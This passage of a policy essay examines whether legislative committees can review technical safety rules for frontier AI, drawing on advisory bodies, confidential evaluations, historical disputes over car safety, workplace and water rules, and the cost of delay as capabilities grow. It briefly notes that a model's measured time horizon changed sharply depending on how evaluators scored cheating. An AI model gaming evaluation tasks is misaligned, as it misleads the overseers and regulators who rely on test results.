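The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has since taken over part of this role. In 2019 it set up a team for science, technology assessment and analytics, which later grew to more than 100 people. GAO published a framework in 2021 for checking how federal agencies use AI, with questions that auditors can ask about data, performance and monitoring. It has also assessed how companies train and test generative AI, and the technology's environmental and human effects.

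GAO already has a narrow role in federal rule review. Under the Congressional Review Act, it must report to the relevant committees on each major rule within 15 days. These reports cover whether the agency completed the required procedural steps, not whether its evidence is sound. Congress tried to fill this gap in 2000 with the Truth in Regulating Act, which authorized a trial in which committees could ask GAO for an independent evaluation of an important rule. The trial never began because Congress didn't fund it.

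European legislatures have smaller advice bodies. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, has a small permanent staff and takes on doctoral students for three-month fellowships. It is best known for its short briefings, which outside experts review before publication. In late 2023 and early 2024 it published an introduction to AI and a briefing on AI policy. In the European Parliament, a group of members runs the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA) with a small secretariat. The panel had 27 members in the 2019–2024 Parliament, commissions much of its research from outside experts, and set up a center for AI in 2019.

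These bodies could help legislators understand why time horizons are uncertain, but they mostly prepare general briefings and long studies. The Illinois committee normally has 45 days to review a rule, while a full technology assessment can take a year or more. A committee would need advisers who could examine a particular test within weeks and already had permission to see the data.

### Secret evidence and company witnesses

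Much of the evidence behind a rule on frontier models will come from the companies the rule regulates. They have some good reasons to keep this evidence private. A detailed account of testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons could help someone build one, and a description of a model's safeguards could help someone get around them. Companies can also use secrecy to hide results that would embarrass them or support a stricter rule.

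Even independent evaluators may face limits on what they can publish. OpenAI gave METR access to two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and to the model's raw written reasoning. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about the results. METR had accepted the same arrangement for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

METR said it understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that OpenAI's review led to no changes in METR's conclusions. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. A committee that asked only whether an evaluator was independent might miss these details.

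Redaction causes a similar problem. If an audit report states that a model passed its safety tests, but the number of attempts and the scoring method are blacked out, members can confirm that the audit took place but cannot judge the result. They could ask for the full report in a closed session, but might then be unable to explain their votes to the public. State legislators generally don't have security clearances, so a state committee would find it harder than a congressional one to review a rule based on classified evidence.

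Committee members may also lack regular access to evaluators. METR has limited capacity and may measure a new model late or not at all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If no independent group had tested a model, members might have to rely on the developer's own results.

Witnesses are easier to question than reports, but they have interests too. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from James Drayson, whose company was building what he called sovereign AI for Britain. He declared that the company's chairman sat in the House of Lords, and Baroness Kennedy added that the chairman was Drayson's father, according to the uncorrected transcript in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Kennedy also declared that she had once served on a Microsoft advisory group.

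Nonprofits may also have something to promote. Iulian Serban of LawZero, a nonprofit that develops what it hopes will be safer AI, told the committee that its first product would be a guardrail for other companies' models. A member then asked the witnesses about guardrails. He also asked, sensibly, whether published international standards for foundation models were fit for purpose. Serban replied that guardrails should cover four categories of risk. Neither he nor the other two witnesses said whether the standards were adequate, and the committee moved on.

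At the same hearing, the consultant Kay Firth-Butterfield said that most foundation models have "up to 60% hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, and that better models do not produce fewer. Such a percentage means little without knowing which questions the models were asked and how their answers were scored. A model might give false answers to most questions in a test designed to trick it but to few of the questions people usually ask. Members could have learned more by asking which test produced the figure than by asking another witness whether hallucinations were a problem.

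### Testing reasons as judges do

Defenders of committee review can point out that American judges, who are generalists, already review technical rules, though they have disagreed about how closely to do so. In a 1976 case about lead in gasoline, Judge David Bazelon of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., wrote that technically illiterate judges were "dangerously unreliable" reviewers of scientific evidence. He thought they should concentrate on whether the EPA had used a fair and open procedure. His colleague Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough about the technical issues to decide whether the agency had acted rationally. The court upheld the agency's limits on lead.

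In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court showed how a generalist can find a flaw in a technical decision without designing a better rule. The federal traffic safety agency had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because it expected drivers to detach the belts. The justices noticed that detachable belts were no reason to drop airbags, and that the agency had not explained why it didn't require airbags alone. They sent the matter back to the agency without deciding how many lives airbags would save.

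A committee could examine the 40-hour rule in the same way. If the regulator said that long tasks showed a model was dangerous, members could ask why it had not required a test of dangerous abilities, such as hacking. If the regulator excluded GPT-5.6 Sol because of the 11-hour estimate, they could ask why it had ignored the other two estimates. The regulator would have to give a reason, and members could judge whether it answered the question.

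The comparison between legislators and judges has limits. Judges work from a full record, hear arguments from opposing lawyers and usually publish their reasons. They must not discuss a case privately with one side. Legislators can meet lobbyists before a vote, and many can object to a rule without explaining how they weighed the evidence. To review rules as courts do, a committee would have to see the regulator's file, hear from technical experts who disagree with each other and put its reasons in writing. Even then, if a regulator gave a clear and consistent explanation for relying on a bad test, members would probably need an outside expert to notice that the test was bad.

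That expert may depend on the companies the rule regulates. Critics of committee review argue that relying on outside expertise could therefore give a company's objections the authority of an elected committee. Hall and Miler's findings support part of this concern, since industry had more resources to help its allies. But health and environmental groups also helped their allies, so the bigger problem is that members may rely on expertise from only one side, rather than that they rely on outside expertise at all.

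Regulators may lack expertise too. In February 2026 three British regulators told the human rights committee that their main difficulty with AI was a shortage of resources, not legal powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). The head of the Equality and Human Rights Commission said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as equivalent to a 35% cut. If a regulator has to rely on companies to explain their own tests, close questioning by a committee may expose that reliance, but neither the committee nor the regulator will be able to check the companies' answers.

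## What happened when legislators reviewed technical safety rules

American legislators have reviewed technical rules on car safety, workplace injuries, water pollution and commercial buildings. In each case someone pointed to a weakness in the agency's rule or evidence, and some of these weaknesses were real. But legislators rarely found them themselves, and when they acted they usually blocked far more than the faulty part. Defenders of review say it catches errors that agencies miss, while critics say it mainly gives organized interests another chance to contest a rule. The two claims are hard to separate because the people who pointed out an error often stood to gain from delay.

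### Seat-belt interlocks and airbags

In the early 1970s most American drivers did not wear seat belts. To protect them anyway, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration decided in 1972 to require passive restraints, meaning airbags or belts that closed automatically, in new cars from August 1975. Until then, manufacturers could instead fit an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Most chose the interlock, which Ford had promoted as an alternative to airbags.

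The interlock raised belt use, as the agency wanted. Leon Robertson, a researcher at an institute funded by insurers, observed about 59% of drivers wearing belts in 1974 models with interlocks, compared with 28% in 1973 models with only a buzzer and a light. But drivers hated it. A bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat could keep a car from starting.

In August 1974 the House voted 339 to 49 for a ban, and President Ford signed it into law that October. The agency could no longer require an interlock, or a warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. It also had to submit any rule requiring more than seat belts to Congress, and the two chambers together could reject the rule within 60 days.

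Members could judge the seat belt interlock without engineering expertise because they and their constituents drove the cars. The agency had correctly predicted that more people would buckle up but had badly misjudged how much inconvenience they would accept. Congress chose convenience over higher belt use, a political choice that elected members could properly make.

The main test of the new veto came in 1977, when the transportation secretary, Brock Adams, ordered passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all new cars by 1984. His department estimated that they would prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year. Carmakers objected to the cost and to the lack of experience on the road, since General Motors had sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags. Insurers, who had their own claims data, supported the rule.

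Senator Robert Griffin of Michigan, the center of the car industry, led the attempt to block the rule. The Senate Commerce Committee endorsed the rule, the Senate voted 65 to 31 to set the veto resolution aside, and the full House never voted on it.

A new administration then canceled the rule in 1981, but the Supreme Court sent the matter back to the agency. In 1991, Congress passed a law requiring airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. The agency estimates that frontal airbags saved more than 50,000 lives through 2017, so the senators who refused to block the rule were right about its main purpose.

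They were relying on an optimistic estimate, though. In 1984 the agency estimated that airbags would save roughly 4,000 to 9,000 lives a year. Early airbags also killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, most of them children. Carmakers had warned about the danger to small children in the 1970s, but they also wanted to avoid the rule, so legislators had reason to discount the warning, which turned out to be true. A veto would not have produced gentler airbags, because Congress could only accept or reject the rule.

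### The ergonomics rule of 2000

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) spent much of the 1990s on injuries caused by heavy lifting, awkward postures and repeated movements, such as back strain and carpal tunnel syndrome. These injuries have several causes, some outside work, and researchers had not established how many lifts or keystrokes a person could safely perform. OSHA therefore mainly required employers to run a program. If a worker reported an injury linked to a risky job, the employer had to analyze the hazards, reduce them and train staff. Frontier AI laws take a similar approach when they require a company to write and follow its own safety framework.

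OSHA issued the rule in November 2000, estimating that it would cost employers $4.5 billion a year, bring $9.1 billion in yearly benefits and prevent 4.6 million injuries over ten years. Business groups put the cost as high as $100 billion a year. In January 2001 a panel of the National Research Council and the Institute of Medicine, which had studied the subject at Congress's request, concluded that physical demands at work contribute to these injuries and that well-designed programs can reduce them. The panel's findings supported OSHA's premise but did not show which cost estimate was more accurate.

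Opponents also made a legal argument, which legislators could weigh without knowing anything about ergonomics. The rule required employers to pay injured workers who had to stay home up to 90% of their earnings for as long as 90 days. The statute that created OSHA forbids the agency from displacing state workers' compensation laws, and critics argued that these payments would do so.

Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which let it cancel the whole rule but not remove only the payments. Senate supporters used a petition to take the resolution away from the labor committee, so the committee that knew the subject never voted on it. The Senate passed the resolution 56 to 44 on March 6, 2001, and the House passed it 223 to 206 the next day after an hour of debate. President Bush signed it on March 20.

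No court decided whether the payments were lawful. OSHA published voluntary guidelines for some industries and has not issued a replacement rule. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, injuries of this kind that kept private-sector workers off the job fell by roughly half between 2000 and 2018. Other workplace injuries fell too, so nobody can tell from those figures how many injuries the rule would have prevented.

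### West Virginia's limits on river pollution

West Virginia's dispute was about how much of each toxic chemical a river may contain if people drink the water and eat the fish for 70 years. The state's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) uses a federal formula, which Cooper (2019), in *Water Quality Standards Public Meeting*, explained to residents on the agency's behalf. In simplified form it is:

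limit = (safe daily dose × body weight) ÷ (water drunk + fish eaten × accumulation factor)

The accumulation factor describes how much more concentrated a chemical becomes in fish than in the water around them. In 2015 the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) updated the inputs for 94 chemicals. It raised the assumed body weight from 70 to 80 kilograms, daily water intake from 2 to 2.4 liters and daily fish intake from 17.5 to 22 grams, and it revised many of the toxicity estimates.

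In 2018 DEP proposed to adopt about 60 of these updates (56 by some accounts). Two-thirds would tighten a limit and one-third would loosen one. The West Virginia Manufacturers Association wanted more study first. According to Public News Service (2019), it argued that West Virginians might differ from other Americans in how much they weighed and how much water and fish they consumed.

A legislator could use a calculator to check how much this argument mattered. A 2008 state telephone survey of 1,687 adults had found that 90% of residents ate no more than 9.9 grams of freshwater fish a day, less than half the federal figure. For a chemical that is 100 times more concentrated in fish than in water, the formula's denominator is 2.4 + 0.022 × 100, or 4.6, with the federal figure and 3.39 with the state figure. Using the state figure therefore makes the limit about 36% looser. For a chemical that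 barely accumulates in fish, the limit changes by less than 1%. The limit also rises in proportion to body weight, so a population that weighs 10% more gets limits 10% looser.

But DEP had already used the state survey. It added the lower fish figure after the public comments and before it sent the rule to the Legislature in July 2018. In November, the Legislative Rule-Making Review Committee still removed the updates at the association's request and told DEP to gather more state data. DEP agreed to withdraw the updates.

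The agency held a public meeting in January 2019 to collect the data and received one new contribution, from a public health researcher who wanted the strictest limits. The association's consultant said she had "just started" to examine the figures that week. Cooper replied that the agency had announced the EPA's updates in 2015 and held a meeting on the equations in September 2017, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Despite Little New Data, DEP Continues Review of Water Quality Standards*.

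One Senate committee then restored the updates, another removed them again, and the Senate passed the bill without them by 20 votes to 12. The association's president emailed delegates letters from more than a dozen businesses and lobby groups less than an hour before the House met to debate the bill, as Mishkin reported for the *Charleston Gazette-Mail*. Delegates rejected an amendment to restore the updates by 64 votes to 34 and passed the bill by 78 to 22.

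Legislators had one good chance to test industry's claims. Dow Chemical and other companies said that the new water pollution limits would require costly equipment changes. A Department of Environmental Protection official told a House committee that, based on a preliminary analysis of Dow's permits, the company could meet most of the limits without trouble. Dow sent a lawyer who could not answer questions, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *W.Va. Legislature Adopts Stripped Down Water Pollution Rule*. The hearing showed that Dow had little evidence for its claim, but most members still voted for delay.

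The Legislature ordered DEP to propose new limits by April 2020 for the 2021 session. DEP proposed 24 updates. According to Allen, who covered the hearings for West Virginia Public Broadcasting, the association's request for state data had little effect on the updates because the agency now used the federal fish figure. By then Ohio and Pennsylvania had adopted their own versions of all 94.

Industry had also complained that laboratories could not measure some of the limits, according to The Dominion Post's *Senate OKs water rule bill that weakens standards for some contaminants*. That would be a sound objection to a particular limit, but not to all of them. About half of the 24 updates made a limit weaker. Senator Charles Trump, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, argued that members who followed the science had to accept its weaker limits along with its stricter ones. This was a fair answer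 to opponents who wanted only the stricter limits, but it gave no reason for the state to wait for the other 32. The House passed the package by 73 votes to 24, according to The Dominion Post's *Bill with weakend drinking water criteria passes House*, and the Senate by 22 to 11.

The state eventually adopted 56 of the 94 updates, according to the West Virginia Rivers Coalition, a campaign group. The present rule, *W. Va. Code R. § 47-2-8*, lets the agency revise the accumulation factor and other inputs for an individual permit or in response to a petition. The public can comment on the resulting permit limits, and the EPA can review them. The committee that had demanded better inputs no longer reviews these revisions, which are among the most technical, because the rule exempts them.

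### Wisconsin's building code

Wisconsin's Department of Safety and Professional Services wanted to update the state's commercial building code from the 2015 to the 2021 edition of a set of widely used model codes. According to the department's *Report to the Legislature*, the new code would require fire sprinklers in more buildings, add inspections and improve energy efficiency. An 11-member council from the affected fields had met monthly since February 2021 to examine the changes.

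The department's evidence on cost was weak. It entered $0 for the cost to businesses, local governments and individuals on the state's standard form, the Wisconsin Department of Administration's *Fiscal Estimate & Economic Impact Analysis* (2023), but acknowledged there that the rule might affect small businesses. Its explanation of the benefits contained no estimate of fires, injuries or deaths prevented.

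The figures for the energy provisions were better. One supporter cited a federal study which found that the provisions would cut construction costs by $1.14 per square foot and save $3.23 per square foot over 30 years. If that was right, the owner of a 50,000-square-foot building would save about $57,000 on construction. The study did not cover sprinklers or the extra inspections. Some supporters had a financial interest, such as a trade association for insulation manufacturers, whose members could expect to sell more under the new code.

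The council's two earlier hearings had produced no major objections, according to a building inspector quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *Legislature’s Rules Committee Kills Updated Building Standards*. But at a joint legislative hearing in July 2023, groups representing manufacturers, small businesses, builders, concrete producers, realtors and property developers registered against the rule. Only a contractors' association testified. Its witness, an architect, described higher costs and asked what the special inspections would add. A department official answered that too many variables affected construction costs to attribute an increase to the code.

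On September 29, 2023, the joint rules committee voted 6 to 4 to block the code indefinitely, with all the Republicans in favor and all the Democrats against. It held no hearing of its own, and members voted on paper without meeting. According to the *Record of Committee Proceedings* (2023) of the Wisconsin Legislature's Joint Committee for Review of Administrative Rules, the main ground was that the department had not worked out the cost of compliance in detail and expressed it as a single dollar figure, as state law required. The majority wrote that without that figure, members could not tell whether the rule would cause undue hardship.

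The complaint was well founded, since legislators can't learn what a sprinkler system costs from an unexplained zero. The committee could see the problem just by comparing the form with the statute. But it blocked every part of the code, including the parts that might have saved builders money, when it could have asked the department for a proper estimate and set a date for reviewing it.

The state's Supreme Court overturned the block in July 2025, and the code took effect on September 1, about two years late (Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services, *Upgraded Commercial Building Code to Take Effect September 1*, 2025). By then, the publisher of the model codes had already released 2024 editions. The delay had benefited builders, who felt "comfortable" after the committee's vote that they would not need to change their plans, The Daily Reporter (2025) reported. Real estate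 and construction groups then backed a bill to postpone the code until April 2026. Both chambers passed it, but the governor vetoed it (Butler, *Wisconsin Pushes Ahead with New Building Codes After Governor's Veto*, 2025).

### What wider studies have measured

These four disputes are well known because they were bitter, and they may not represent the hundreds of rules that committees pass each year without argument. In the classic study of federal practice, *Congressional Control of Administrative Regulation* (1977), the law professors Harold Bruff and Ernest Gellhorn traced how agencies and committees had dealt with each other in five programs whose rules were open to a legislative veto, including programs on education, energy and campaign finance.

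Formal vetoes were uncommon, but agencies routinely bargained with committee members and staff over the content of rules. Much of this bargaining happened out of public view, and it gave organized groups another chance to win changes. Bruff and Gellhorn found that reviewers concentrated on policy disputes and paid much less attention to whether a rule was lawful or well supported. They studied only a few programs, which let them describe the negotiations in detail, but those programs were unusually contentious.

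The clearest conflict of interest was over campaign finance. In 1975 the Senate rejected a rule on the private funds that members used to run their offices, and the House rejected one on where candidates had to file their reports. Legislators understood both subjects very well, but they were not impartial because the rules applied to them.

For *52 Experiments with Regulatory Review*, Jason Schwartz (2010) studied the laws of all 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, surveyed people involved in rulemaking, and graded each review system against a list of principles for good review. The average grade was a D+. Many reviewers lacked both the staff and the economic training to examine an agency's analysis, and they tended to look more for burdens on business than for protections the agency had left out. The grades measure the quality of procedures, so they don't show how many bad rules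 a committee stopped.

Later researchers have had more data but have mostly counted rules. Boushey and McGrath (2016), in a study separate from their work on legislators' pay, examined more than 150,000 state rules from 1994 to 2010. They found that agencies wrote more rules when different parties controlled the legislature and the governor's office, and that the increase was sharpest in states whose legislatures could not veto rules. A veto therefore seems to restrain agencies most when the legislature and the governor disagree about policy. Wisconsin's building code fits this pattern, since the state had a Democratic governor and a Republican legislature in 2023.

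*Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a statistical comparison of the 50 states, found limited evidence that review by legislators or an independent agency reduces new regulation. Automatic expiry dates for rules had the strongest effect. A veto may still matter, mainly under divided government, while having little effect on the total amount of regulation in an average year. These results don't show whether the rules that agencies abandoned were bad.

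Surveys of officials, like the one by Gerber and colleagues, measure opinions rather than changes to rules. According to the Cato Institute, Neal Woods surveyed officials for a 2004 article and found that they thought oversight by governors was more effective than oversight by legislators. In its summary of the literature, the institute describes the results on legislative review as mixed.

*Oversight and Insight (2007)*, a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, draws a more hopeful lesson from the states. It argues that state legislatures review regulations deliberately and systematically, which Congress does not do. Such review can protect people who have no lobbyists to complain for them.

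### Errors caught and second hearings

Wisconsin's joint rules committee once used its review power to help migrant workers, who had little political influence. It suspended a rule that let employers pay some of them less than the minimum wage, and voted to change the wording to protect workers who moved between seasonal harvests. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2025 decision, the state's labor department told employers to ignore the changes and unsuccessfully challenged the committee's power to suspend rules. Members did not need technical advice to see that the rule was unfair. But the same committee later blocked an entire building code.

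The table compares the errors in the four disputes with what legislators did about them.

| Rule | Was there a real defect? | Who pressed the objection | What legislators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock, 1974 | Yes, drivers would not tolerate it | Drivers | Banned the device |
| Passive restraints, 1977 | Yes, an optimistic estimate and a risk to children | Carmakers | Let the rule stand |
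| Ergonomics, 2001 | Possibly, a conflict with workers' compensation law | Employers | Canceled the whole rule |
| West Virginia water limits, 2018–19 | Perhaps for limits that laboratories could not measure | Manufacturers | Removed all the updates for two years |
| Wisconsin building code, 2023 | Yes, the cost estimate was inadequate | Builders and other business groups | Blocked the whole code indefinitely |

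There is therefore some support for the claim that review catches errors, but mostly errors that an ordinary reader could see. In Wisconsin, the inadequate cost estimate was visible on the form, and in 2016 members of the European Parliament could see that an official method predicted profits on products that had lost money. Legislators did worse with errors hidden in the analysis. The 1977 debate did not produce a more accurate estimate of lives saved, and nobody on West Virginia's committee stopped the request for state fish data that the agency had already used.

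The second claim is strongest in West Virginia, where manufacturers had years to put forward their own figures, produced almost none, and still won a delay from the Legislature. In Wisconsin, the main opponents had not objected strongly at earlier hearings, so the legislative hearing was closer to a first hearing than a second. That may be worse for the quality of a rule, because an industry that knows it can go to a committee later has less reason to bring its evidence to the agency, where engineers could test it.

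But organized interests do not always win. Carmakers lost in 1977 even though they were among the largest employers in the country. They faced insurers with their own money and data, a Senate committee that had studied the rule, and a procedure that required both chambers to act. Wisconsin's building inspectors and engineers also had expertise, but the committee voted without first inviting them to speak, and six votes were enough to decide the outcome.

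### How far the lessons apply to AI

Frontier AI is harder to measure than anything in these disputes. West Virginia's legislators could not settle a disagreement over how much fish residents eat, even though both sides accepted the same formula. Switching from the federal consumption figure to the state one could not loosen a limit by much more than a factor of two. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose more than twentyfold when the evaluators changed how they scored cheating, and legislators would have even more trouble settling a disagreement over that scoring.

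Evidence about whether a rule prevents a rare catastrophe also arrives more slowly, if at all. Researchers could count drivers wearing belts within months of the interlock's arrival and later compare deaths in cars with and without airbags, but they have no similar counts for a rare catastrophe. If a committee weakened such a rule and no catastrophe followed for five years, members could not tell whether they had removed a useless burden or had been lucky.

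Legislators reviewing building codes can draw on experience from other states. Wisconsin's members could ask what other states had adopted and how builders there had coped, and West Virginia's could look at Ohio and Pennsylvania. The model codes are also revised every three years, after inspectors and engineers have used the previous edition. The first laws on frontier AI models are too recent to provide much experience of this kind, although a committee could still ask why its regulator had departed from the approach in California or the European Union.

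The ergonomics rule may be the closest precedent, because OSHA also had no agreed number for a safe level of exposure and told employers to manage the risk themselves. Opponents could call the rule vague. They could also offer a cost estimate more than 20 times OSHA's, and no one in Congress could settle the difference. A regulator that set minimum requirements for AI frameworks would be open to both objections.

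Only a few AI companies are regulated, but American carmaking was also concentrated in the 1970s, when three manufacturers dominated it. Insurers paid for crashes and kept records of them, so they had both a reason and the means to contradict the carmakers. Academic researchers, safety groups and independent evaluators could do the same for AI, but many of them need a developer's permission to test its newest models or publish what they learn. Independent verification organizations could become better-informed supporters of strict rules, though they would profit from those rules much as insulation manufacturers would have profited from Wisconsin's code.

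West Virginia's regulator could challenge Dow because it held the company's discharge permits and could compare them with the proposed limits. If an AI developer told a committee that a new safety test was impossible to run, the regulator would need similar access to the company's models and test results to check the claim.

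## What delay costs when models change within weeks

A committee needs time to check a company's claims, and developers release new models while it works. Legislative review of a rule commonly takes six weeks to six months. If the recent trend continued, the length of the tasks that leading AI models can complete would grow by about 30% in six weeks and almost triple in six months. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how often review corrects a bad rule, and on whether the rule adds protection or removes it.

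### How long review takes

Delay is a problem mainly where the rule has to wait for the review to end.

| Review | Length | Does the rule wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois joint committee | 45 days, or up to 135 with extensions | Yes |
| Connecticut committee | Up to 65 days | Yes |
| Kentucky subject committee | Up to 90 days | Yes |
| Iowa delay power | 70 days, or until the next session ends | Yes, if the committee uses the power |
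| West Virginia legislature | Until it passes a bill, which can take a year or more | Yes |
| U.S. Congress, major rules | At least 60 days | Yes |
| British negative procedure | Usually 40 days | No |
| British affirmative procedure | Normally six to eight weeks | Yes |
| Ofcom's codes in Britain | 40 days, then 21 more before the code takes effect | Yes |
| Australian disallowance | Up to 30 sitting days, which can span several months | No |
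| Canadian joint committee | No fixed limit | No |
| EU delegated acts | Three months, or six with an extension | Yes |
| South Korean committee | No fixed limit | No |

### Two measures of the pace of AI

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The lead has changed at least twice since June. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 by November 11.

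A 45-day review in Illinois therefore fits within the time a model typically stays in the lead, while a six-month review in the European Parliament would span three to four such periods. But a new leader doesn't necessarily make a rule out of date. Epoch counts any gain, however small, and some gaps between models are within the margin of error. A rule on incident reporting works the same way whichever model is ahead, but one that names a benchmark and a passing score is more likely to need changing, because every new model may soon pass.

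The other measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's original data, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's January 2026 update gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a news report on METR's next major update, gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier trend and says some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

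The growth during a delay follows from the doubling time:

growth = 2^(d/T)

Here d is the delay and T is the doubling time, both in days. If T is 122 days, or about four months, a 90-day delay is roughly three-quarters of the doubling time, and the time horizon grows by a factor of about 1.7. The table shows how much the result depends on the doubling time.

| Delay | T = 89 days | T = 122 days | T = 213 days (seven months) |
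|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 90 days | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 180 days | 4.1 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 12 hours when a regulator proposes the 40-hour rule for extra safeguards. If the time horizon doubles every 122 days, a model would reach 40 hours in about 212 days. A 45-day review would use up about a fifth of that time, and a 180-day review about 85%.

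### Capability is not risk

The formula measures growth in capability, not risk. A model that can handle software tasks 2.8 times as long is not 2.8 times as likely to cause a catastrophe, because the danger also depends on whether the model has particular harmful skills, who can use it and how well its safeguards work. Risk might barely change over several doublings and then rise sharply once a model could complete the last difficult step of an attack.

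Increasing the time horizon by the same factor may not represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took two minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

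The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If the doubling time is within 10% of 122 days, time horizons would grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 over 180 days. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long people take could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would matter more for a rule with a 40-hour threshold than for an estimate of the effects of delay.

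The trend may not hold. On its earlier set of tasks, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The update included more tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on those. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

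Evidence from real work is mixed too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task they could complete at low reliability grew rapidly. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80% reliability, this length grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

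Progress could also speed up. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Legislators could not check this estimate themselves. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

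### When review is worth its delay

A legislature can compare what review is likely to prevent with what might go wrong while a good rule waits. Review is worth its delay if

c × B > g × h × d

where c is the chance that the rule is bad and review corrects it, B is the harm avoided by the correction, g is the chance that the rule is good, h is the expected harm for each day a good rule waits, and d is the delay in days.

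The numbers in the next two examples are invented. In the first, a regulator proposes to require stricter cybersecurity tests before developers use a new model internally. The rule has an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being bad. The committee corrects one bad rule in four, so c is 5%. Each correction avoids $400 million in harm, which makes the expected benefit of review $20 million. If the rule is good, each day without it costs the public an expected $500,000.

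In the second example, the regulator proposes to raise the computing threshold, which would free some developers from their duties. The chances and the $400 million stay the same. But if the increase is a good idea, waiting costs developers only $100,000 a day in unnecessary compliance work.

| Delay | Expected benefit of review | Cost of delaying the stricter rule | Cost of delaying the looser rule |
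|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | $20 million | $18 million | $3.6 million |
| 90 days | $20 million | $36 million | $7.2 million |
| 180 days | $20 million | $72 million | $14.4 million |

Review is worthwhile for up to 50 days for the stricter rule and 250 days for the looser one. Delaying the looser rule also keeps existing protection in place, which is a further benefit if the rule is a mistake. For example, if a bad looser rule would cause $200,000 of harm a day, a 180-day delay would add $7.2 million to the expected benefit of review. A full calculation would also count the costs companies avoid when a bad strict rule is delayed.

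If the daily harm from waiting also doubled every 122 days, delaying the stricter rule by 45 days would cost about $20.5 million instead of $18 million, slightly more than the review was worth. There is no evidence that harm grows at that rate, but a legislature that expects risk to rise should keep reviews of protective rules short.

The result depends even more on how good the committee is. In the disputes over car safety, water pollution and building codes, legislators mostly responded to errors that any reader could see. If this committee corrected only one bad rule in 20, the benefit of review would fall to $4 million, enough to justify delaying the stricter rule by only 10 days. A committee can also make a good rule worse. A 3% chance of doing $400 million of harm that way would reduce the original benefit by $12 million and cut the justified delay from 50 days to 20.

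A longer review might catch more errors, but to justify a 90-day delay to the stricter rule, the committee would need to correct 45% of bad rules instead of 25%. New evidence that arrives during the review may help. Rodriguez recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models were yet accelerating its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR's report, published on November 5, put the company's overall pace of improvement close to that level and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. A committee that began a six-month review in August could have considered both documents, but a 45-day review would have ended before METR's report came out.

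### Delays outside the legislature

Drafting, consultation and litigation often take longer than legislative review. If the Illinois emergency agency spent a year drafting a rule on auditors, 60 days taking and answering public comments, and 45 days before the joint committee, the committee stage would take up less than 10% of the total time. Parliament's part in Ofcom's codes on protecting children lasted about three months, from April to July 2025, but the parent statute dated from 2023. West Virginia's agency proposed its water pollution limits three years after the federal update.

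Regulators can also wait too long to start. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of coverage thresholds only every two years. With a doubling time of 122 days, the time horizon would grow more than 60-fold between reviews, although nobody should rely on the trend for that long. The European Commission spent at least ten months considering a new computing threshold, while Parliament's usual review would take three months.

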